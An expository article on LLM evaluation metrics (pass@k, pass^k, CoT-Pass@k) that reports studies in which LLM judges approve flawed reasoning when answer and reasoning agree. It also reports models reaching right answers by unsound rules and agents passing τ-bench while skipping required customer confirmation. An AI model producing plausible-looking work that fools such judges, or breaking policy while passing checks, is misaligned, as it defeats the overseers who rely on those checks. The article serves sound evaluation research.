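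Hariri and colleagues also report that their rankings settle faster than those based on pass@k. On problems from a 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament, their method needed an average of about 44 attempts per question to reach the final order of 11 models, compared with about 70 for the best pass@k score. However, they took the final order from their own method after 80 attempts, which is the order by average accuracy. If pass@8 ranked two models differently because it measures something other than average accuracy, this comparison would count the difference as an error. The result is a good reason not to use pass@k as a substitute for average accuracy, but it doesn't show that pass@k is a poor measure of what a model can solve when given several attempts.

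The same approach can estimate the uncertainty of the other scores. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes how to do this for pass@k on a single question, and the calculation for pass^k is similar. If all success rates are assumed equally likely at the start, then after eight successes in eight attempts, the chance that the next eight will all succeed is 9/17, or 53%. That may be too low for a model that solves most tasks every time. Estimating the uncertainty of a whole benchmark's score therefore requires a larger statistical model that also estimates how success rates vary between questions.

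More attempts can't make up for having few tasks. Milletarì and Kundu divide the variance of an average success rate into two parts. With *M* tasks and *N* attempts at each,

variance = *v*/*M* + *q*/(*M* · *N*),

where *v* is the variance of the success probabilities across tasks and *q* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*). Only the second part shrinks with extra attempts. In their simulation of 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, the standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks would have given 2.5. For model Y, *q* is 0, so repeating the tasks adds no precision at all. The standard deviation in *Don't Pass@k* covers only the uncertainty from repeated attempts at a fixed set of questions, so it is too small for predicting performance on new ones.

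### When reliability matters more than reach

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems that assist a person from systems that act alone. A programmer can reject a bad suggestion before it does damage, but a customer-service agent's mistaken refund takes effect at once. X may therefore help a programmer even though an agent with the same success rate would be useless without supervision.

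Even for unsupervised work, pass^k isn't always the right score. If a company handles 1,000 separate requests, the expected number of failures depends only on the average success rate. A model that solves every request with probability 0.5 and one that always solves the same half both fail about 500 times. The second is still easier to work with, because staff can learn which requests to handle themselves. Success on all *k* attempts matters directly when one failure ruins the whole series, as in a process that repeats the same step many times. An agent with a 99% success rate completes 100 such steps without a failure only 37% of the time.

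A consistent model is not necessarily accurate. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by averaging (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup> over tasks, which gives 1 to a task that a model always solves or always fails. X scores 0.36 and Y scores 1, the same as a model that never solved anything. They use the measure to separate consistency from accuracy, so readers need both figures. In their tests of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task, even the newest models often solved a task in one run and failed it in another. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps partly because they failed the same tasks every time.

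Pass^k gives no credit for consistent failure, but it can reward a bad method that produces the right result every time. In τ-bench, an agent that processes a return without asking the customer to confirm breaks the shop's policy, yet it can pass every attempt because the database ends in the right state. The solver who wrongly believes that every even power of 7 ends in 1 will also give the correct last digit of 7<sup>100</sup> every time. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) points out that G-Pass@k, Cover@τ and the Bayesian estimate do not examine the reasoning either, so they would also miss this solver's error.

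## Requiring the reasoning to be right as well as the answer

A *judged reasoning score* counts an attempt as a success only if the answer is right and a judge approves the reasoning. The judge may be a person or another language model. Under this score, the solver with the false belief about even powers of 7 may get no credit, even when its answer is right.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, introduced a score of this kind called CoT-Pass@k. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.) Suppose a model makes *n* attempts at a problem, *c* of them end in the right answer, and the judge approves the reasoning in *d* of those *c*. The score is the pass@k estimator with *d* in place of *c*:

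CoT-Pass@*k* ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *d*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

It can't exceed pass@k, because *d* can't exceed *c*. Wen and colleagues also track *d*/*c*, the share of right answers that come with approved reasoning.

A judge can read programs in the same way. Of the first four programs for the small ARC puzzle, the general and skip-one programs got both test grids right, so pass@2 is 5/6. A judge who knows the intended rule would approve only the general program, so the judged score is 1 − C(3, 2)/C(4, 2) = 1/2. The judge would approve none of the later programs, P1 to P4, so their score would be 0, although P1, P2 and P4 pass the reference check.

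Some papers use the name differently. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) uses "CoT-Pass@1" for final-answer accuracy alone and reports the validity of the reasoning separately.

### A dispute about what reinforcement learning adds

Wen and colleagues designed the score to settle a dispute over why a base model (the version before reinforcement learning) often overtakes the trained one on pass@k at large *k*. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the pattern across several model families and training methods. They proposed that the base model already contains all the correct lines of reasoning, and that training only makes them more likely while narrowing the model's range. Wen and colleagues replied that many of the base model's extra successes at large *k* are right answers reached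 by wrong reasoning.

Their theoretical argument concerns GRPO, the training method that compares each attempt with its group's average. Let *p* be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, and suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α and unsound reasoning with probability β. The average reward is *p*α + (1 − *p*)β. Sound attempts therefore beat the average by

α − [*p*α + (1 − *p*)β] = (1 − *p*)(α − β),

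and unsound attempts fall short of it by *p*(α − β). With *p* = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, sound attempts are 0.48 above the average and unsound ones 0.12 below. (GRPO then divides both figures by the group's standard deviation, which doesn't change their signs.) As long as α is greater than β, training makes sound reasoning more common even though nobody checks it.

The argument doesn't settle the dispute, however, because training that only made the base model's existing sound solutions more frequent would raise *p* in the same way. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that α may not exceed β everywhere, in which case training can reinforce a bias that happens to give right answers.

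To test the dispute itself, they compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning, on five benchmarks with *k* up to 1,024. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, judged each solution three times. The researchers reported results for solutions approved at least once, at least twice and all three times.

The base model caught up with the trained one under pass@k and sometimes overtook it, but under CoT-Pass@k the trained model stayed ahead at every *k* on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The lead was larger on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. On two easier benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC23, training made little difference because the base model found acceptable solutions within a few tries. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, training brought no improvement. The evidence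 for new reasoning ability therefore comes from two competitions with 30 problems each.

Wen and colleagues also repeated the training and tracked the model throughout. The share of right answers whose reasoning the judge approved rose from the first steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but the judge still found flaws in a substantial fraction of the solutions. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning encourages correct reasoning, and kept that conclusion in the version published in 2026.

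One of their examples shows how a bad argument can reach the right answer on a problem where a blind guess has almost no chance of being correct. The problem concerns rhombuses *ABCD* with corners on the hyperbola *x*²/20 − *y*²/24 = 1 and diagonals that cross at the origin. It asks for the greatest number that is less than *BD*² for every such rhombus, which is 480. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly assumed that the rhombus had to be a square, for which *BD*² is 960. It also placed a point of the hyperbola at (*a*/2, *a*/2), where *a* is the length of the diagonal, as if that point were *a*/2 from the origin, when it is *a*/√2 away. This second mistake halved the result to 480. The judge objected to both mistakes.

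### Testing the judge with damaged solutions

CoT-Pass@k is only as reliable as its judge's verdicts. Wen and colleagues checked some verdicts by hand on hard problems, and argued that three assessments reduce the risk of error. If a judge wrongly approves a flawed solution with probability *q*, and its mistakes are independent, it does so three times in a row with probability *q*<sup>3</sup>. But the mistakes may not be independent, because a judge may overlook the same flaw every time.

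In September 2026, Taşaltı and colleagues published a direct test of the judging step. They took 720 solutions with correct final answers from two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. The problems came from five sets: the 2026 AIME in English, Turkish and Portuguese; a Turkish olympiad; and Portuguese school examinations. Software made four damaged copies of each solution, for 3,600 versions including the originals. Every changed number was close to the original, such as 241 for 240.

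DeepSeek V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and the original judge (R1-distill for short) each judged every version three times, using Wen and colleagues' instructions. The majority of a model's three verdicts decided its judgment. The table's second column illustrates each edit on a short solution for the last digit of 7<sup>100</sup>, and the other columns give the share of versions that each judge accepted in the experiment.

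| Version | Illustration | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean copy | Last digits repeat as 7, 9, 3, 1; 100 is a multiple of 4; answer 1 | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed mid-solution | The cycle reads 7, 9, 4, 1; answer 1 | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | The remark about multiples of 4 is missing; answer 1 | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | The reasoning still leads to 1; answer 2 | 18% | 34% | 71% |
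| Wrong answer carried through the whole solution | The cycle reads 7, 9, 3, 2; answer 2 | 25% | 54% | 62% |

In the second and third rows the answer is still right, so a judge can object only to the reasoning. Changing a number made no measurable difference to any judge's figures, and deleting a quarter of the reasoning lowered them by 3 to 8 points. The fourth row shows that V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 can reject solutions, but they rejected many only when the final answer was wrong.

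The last two rows show that both judges accepted a solution more often when the wrong answer was carried through the reasoning than when only the final line was changed. Carrying the error through adds false statements, so a judge that checked the mathematics should reject these solutions at least as often. Their only improvement is that the reasoning and the answer agree again. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that this agreement dominates the two judges' verdicts.

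The evidence for this is stronger for Qwen3.6, whose acceptance rose by 20 points, than for V4-Flash, whose acceptance rose by 6.5. V4-Flash still rejected three quarters of the consistent wrong solutions, so it must have detected the errors some other way, perhaps by solving the problem itself or by recognizing that the last calculation no longer produced the stated number. It also rejected large errors more often, accepting 34% of consistent wrong answers within 1% of the true value but only 9% of those more than twice the true value. R1-distill doesn't fit the agreement explanation, since it accepted the consistent version less often. It accepted most solutions, including 71% of those whose last line contradicted the reasoning.

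In CoT-Pass@k, the answer key removes every wrong answer before the judge sees the solutions, so the judge's only task is to find bad reasoning behind right answers, as in the second and third rows. Repeated judging wouldn't have helped much, because V4-Flash approved 90% of the solutions with a changed number all three times it assessed them.

These errors are artificial, though, and some may have been harmless. Nobody checked by hand whether each changed number affected the later steps. The solutions were long, with medians of 12,000 to 24,000 tokens on the competition problems, and a wrong figure in a side calculation may not undermine the whole argument. The solution to the rhombus problem was wrong from its first line, and the original judge noticed. So the judges may well catch a false premise but miss one wrong number in an otherwise complete solution.

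### Why the judge now changes so little

Taşaltı and colleagues also measured how much the judge lowers the scores of older and newer models. They used Qwen3.6 as the judge, 64 attempts per problem, and all the problem sets except the Portuguese examinations. For four models from Qwen2.5, the family that Wen and colleagues studied, CoT-Pass@64 averaged 19.7 points below pass@64. For six newer models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, the gap was 4.1 points.

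With 64 attempts and *k* = 64, the gap is the share of problems that have at least one right answer but none with approved reasoning. It shrank partly because the judge approved the reasoning behind 94.8% of the newer models' right answers, compared with 61.6% of the older models'. The newer models also tend to have dozens of right answers to any problem they can solve, and only one needs approval for the problem to get full credit. A problem with 40 right answers still gets full credit if the judge rejects 20 of them.

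The second reason doesn't explain everything. On problems where a model had only one or two right answers, the newer models kept their credit 68% of the time and the older ones 24%.

At *k* = 1 the gaps are similar, at 2.7 points for the older models and 2.0 for the newer, but the judge took away a much larger share of the older models' credit. They were right in only 7.0% of their attempts and lost more than a third of their credit, while the newer models were right in about 38% and lost about a twentieth. The ratio *d*/*c* shows this directly and is easier to interpret than the gap.

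A higher approval rate could mean that newer models reason better when they get the answer right, or that they write in a way the judges favor. The judge's instructions list missing steps and incomplete justification as errors, so a brief but valid solution can fail where a longer one passes. The same doubt applies to the lead Wen and colleagues found for the trained model, since training may have made its solutions more thorough in appearance as well as in substance. Four different judges gave the Qwen2.5 models similar average gaps, between 19.7 and 21.5 points, but a shared preference among the judges could also explain that agreement.

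As with judged programs, a large *k* gives the judge more chances to approve bad work. If a judge has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving each of 20 badly reasoned right answers, it will approve at least one 88% of the time. Dragoi and colleagues point out that Cover@τ could include a check of the reasoning, so that a set share of attempts would need to produce approved solutions.

Some of the remaining gap arises because a judge that reaches its token limit gives no verdict, so a solution may lose its majority without any judge having rejected it. When the newer models reasoned at length before answering, the gap at *k* = 64 was 5.7 points with Gemma 4 as the judge and 1.4 with Qwen3.6 judging the same solutions. Counting Gemma 4's unfinished assessments as approvals removed 92.7% of the 5.7-point gap.

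Taşaltı and colleagues recommend two checks before treating a judged score as evidence about reasoning. The first is to publish how often the judge approves solutions with right answers but deliberately damaged reasoning. If the damage doesn't change the approval rate, the score can't distinguish sound reasoning from damaged reasoning. The second is to report the judged score next to the plain one, at more than one token limit and with the model's extended reasoning both on and off. On the English AIME, a higher limit raised pass@64 for the two Qwen3.5 models from 40.0% to 96.7%, while the difference between pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 stayed at zero.

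The newer models in the audit had at most 9 billion parameters, and none of the judges was a leading laboratory's best model. Stronger judges might do better on the same damaged solutions. The first check would test this and needs only a few hundred solutions.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures the role of the reasoning without having a judge assess it. One test cuts the reasoning short and records whether the model's answer changes. Another gives the reasoning to a second model and records whether it can recover the answer. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy but didn't generally improve either result, partly because models could solve many of the puzzles without writing out any reasoning. These tests can't replace a check for correctness, because wrong reasoning can pass both. The false belief about even powers of 7, for example,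 determines that solver's answer, and a reader can recover the answer from it.

### The rules behind correct ARC grids

Each ARC puzzle is designed around a rule, so a person can compare a solver's stated rule with the intended one. Beger, Yi and colleagues did this for ConceptARC in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). They tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all released in the first half of 2025 and long since surpassed by newer models. Each model made one attempt at each of the 480 test inputs, which the researchers counted as separate tasks, and returned a grid and a rule in words. They took human rules from the original ConceptARC study, whose participants had written down how they solved the puzzles.

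The researchers sorted the rules by hand into three classes. An *intended* rule uses the idea the puzzle was designed to test. An *unintended* rule fits all the worked examples but relies on a different idea. An *incorrect* rule fails on the worked examples. Four annotators independently classified the same 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed 84.8% of the time.

In one puzzle, the input is a row of colours and the output is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This gives the right output on both the worked examples and the test, but it depends on the arbitrary numbers that stand for the colours in the text version of the puzzle. P4, the highest-number program, depends on them too.

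With text input and a medium reasoning setting, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right and people got 73.0%. Gemini scored 66.0% and Claude 60.2%. To compare rules, Beger and colleagues used runs in which the models could also execute Python code, which lowered the scores slightly. The next table combines those scores with the published shares of each class of rule.

| Solver | Right grid | Right grid and a rule that fits the examples | Right grid and the intended rule |
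|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 70.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 55.6% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 49.4% | 44.2% |
| People | 73.0% | 69.4% | 66.5% |

Unintended rules accounted for 20.9% of o3's correct grids, 19.7% of Gemini's, 9.5% of Claude's and 3.9% of people's. Incorrect rules accounted for another 6.3%, 7.9%, 9.1% and 5.0%, respectively. If a scorer accepts unintended rules, o3 does slightly better than people, but otherwise people lead by more than 11 points.

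The human figures are less certain than they look because about 19% of the people's right grids came with no usable rule. The table's figures are calculated as if these grids had the same mix of rules as the rest. If none of the missing rules had been the intended one, the last figure for people would be 54.0%, just below o3's. That is an extreme assumption, but the size of the human lead depends on the missing rules.

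Models used unintended rules much more for some concepts than for others. On average across the 16 concepts, 29.8% of the rules that fitted the examples were unintended. The share reached 70.6% for puzzles about which shape lies on top of a stack and 52.3% for puzzles about removing stray cells. In one stacking puzzle, Claude identified the bottom shape as the colour that filled the smallest part of its bounding box, which happened to be true in the examples.

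### When the model sees pictures

When the tasks were given as images instead of text, accuracy understated how often the models found the intended rule. Even with Python, o3 produced the right grid for 29.2% of tasks but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. The corresponding figures were 5.8% and 23.5% for Gemini, and 6.9% and 14.4% for Claude.

Most of the lost accuracy seems to come from errors in seeing and copying the grids. The models often misjudged a grid's size or put objects slightly out of place, and Beger and colleagues found such visual errors in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. When the tasks were given as images instead of text, o3's rate of correct grids fell by about 46 points, but its rate of finding the intended rule fell by only about 17. The images made the rules harder to find, but by much less than the grid scores alone suggest.

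A judged score in the style of CoT-Pass@k wouldn't show any of this. It gives credit only when the answer is right and the reasoning is approved, so it can only lower a score based on answers alone. To show that a model understood a puzzle it got wrong, a scorer also has to judge the rules behind wrong answers and report those results separately.

### Whether an unintended rule is a mistake

Beger and colleagues explicitly decline to call unintended rules incorrect. Any set of worked examples fits more than one rule, and the answer key follows the one the designer chose. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues call rules that reproduce every example but not the test output "arguably equally valid".

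Unintended rules are a problem because they often fail on a new input. The published shares imply that, in the runs with Python, o3 produced the right grid about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule and about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. The comparison is partly circular, since the intended rule defines the right grid. But it does show that the unintended rules were seldom rewordings of the intended one, since rewordings would have produced the same grids.

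A second objection applies to rules that use the colour numbers. Renumbering the colours leaves the puzzle unchanged for a person but changes what such a rule does. In a preliminary test, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?" and gave the puzzles to a later model, GPT-5.2. On the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, its accuracy fell from 77.2% and 80.8% in two runs to 63.2% and 67.1%. They take this as a sign that the model had adapted to the digits. Punctuation grids may also be harder for a language model to read, so the drop alone doesn't show how much the model relied on unintended rules.

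It is unclear how often this problem arises. LeGris and colleagues searched for programs that reproduced people's and models' wrong answers to ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and found them for about half. Of the reproduced errors, only 1.7% of those made by people and 6.7% of those made by Qwen3.5-27B came from a rule that fitted every example. In the ConceptARC study, by contrast, 52% of o3's wrong grids came with an unintended rule that fitted the examples. The studies used different benchmarks, models and methods. LeGris and colleagues searched for programs a few changed lines away from a correct solution, so they may have missed more distant rules, such as one about the second-smallest colour number.

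More test inputs can expose unintended rules without a judge. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test inputs each. Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate model they tested, solved at least one input in 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.2%. Many of its successes on single inputs are therefore weak evidence that it had the rule. Some of the failures are probably copying errors, though, because the model wrote out each grid itself.

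### Whether the stated rule is the one the model used

A model can also solve a puzzle in one way and describe it in another. Beger and colleagues compared the rules with the grids and found that the two agreed in over 90% of the cases examined, for every model and for both text and images, including 98.1% for o3 with text.

This shows that the stated rules are related to the answers, but it can't always show which rule a model used. On the first test case of the small ARC puzzle, "use the colour of the one coloured cell" and "use the highest number" both give four 8s. A model could follow one rule and state the other, and its grid would match both.

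Wrong grids are better evidence of whether o3 applied the rule it stated, because the intended rule would have produced a different grid. o3 stated an unintended rule and produced a wrong grid in about 13% of text tasks, but its rule and grid disagreed in only about 2%. So for most of the wrong grids with unintended rules, o3 must have applied the rule it stated or one that gives the same grid.

The rule a model states can also change from one attempt to the next. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the test inputs three times, o3's rules fell into the same class in all three runs only 54% of the time, although the overall share of rules in each class hardly changed. The shares therefore show how often a model finds the intended idea, but a single rule is weak evidence of how the model would approach the same puzzle again.

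A model that has really found a rule should be able to use it in more than one way. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tests this along five dimensions, one of which is producing the output for a new input. Some of its questions use deliberately corrupted input-output pairs, so a model can get the usual test grid right and still fail these questions.
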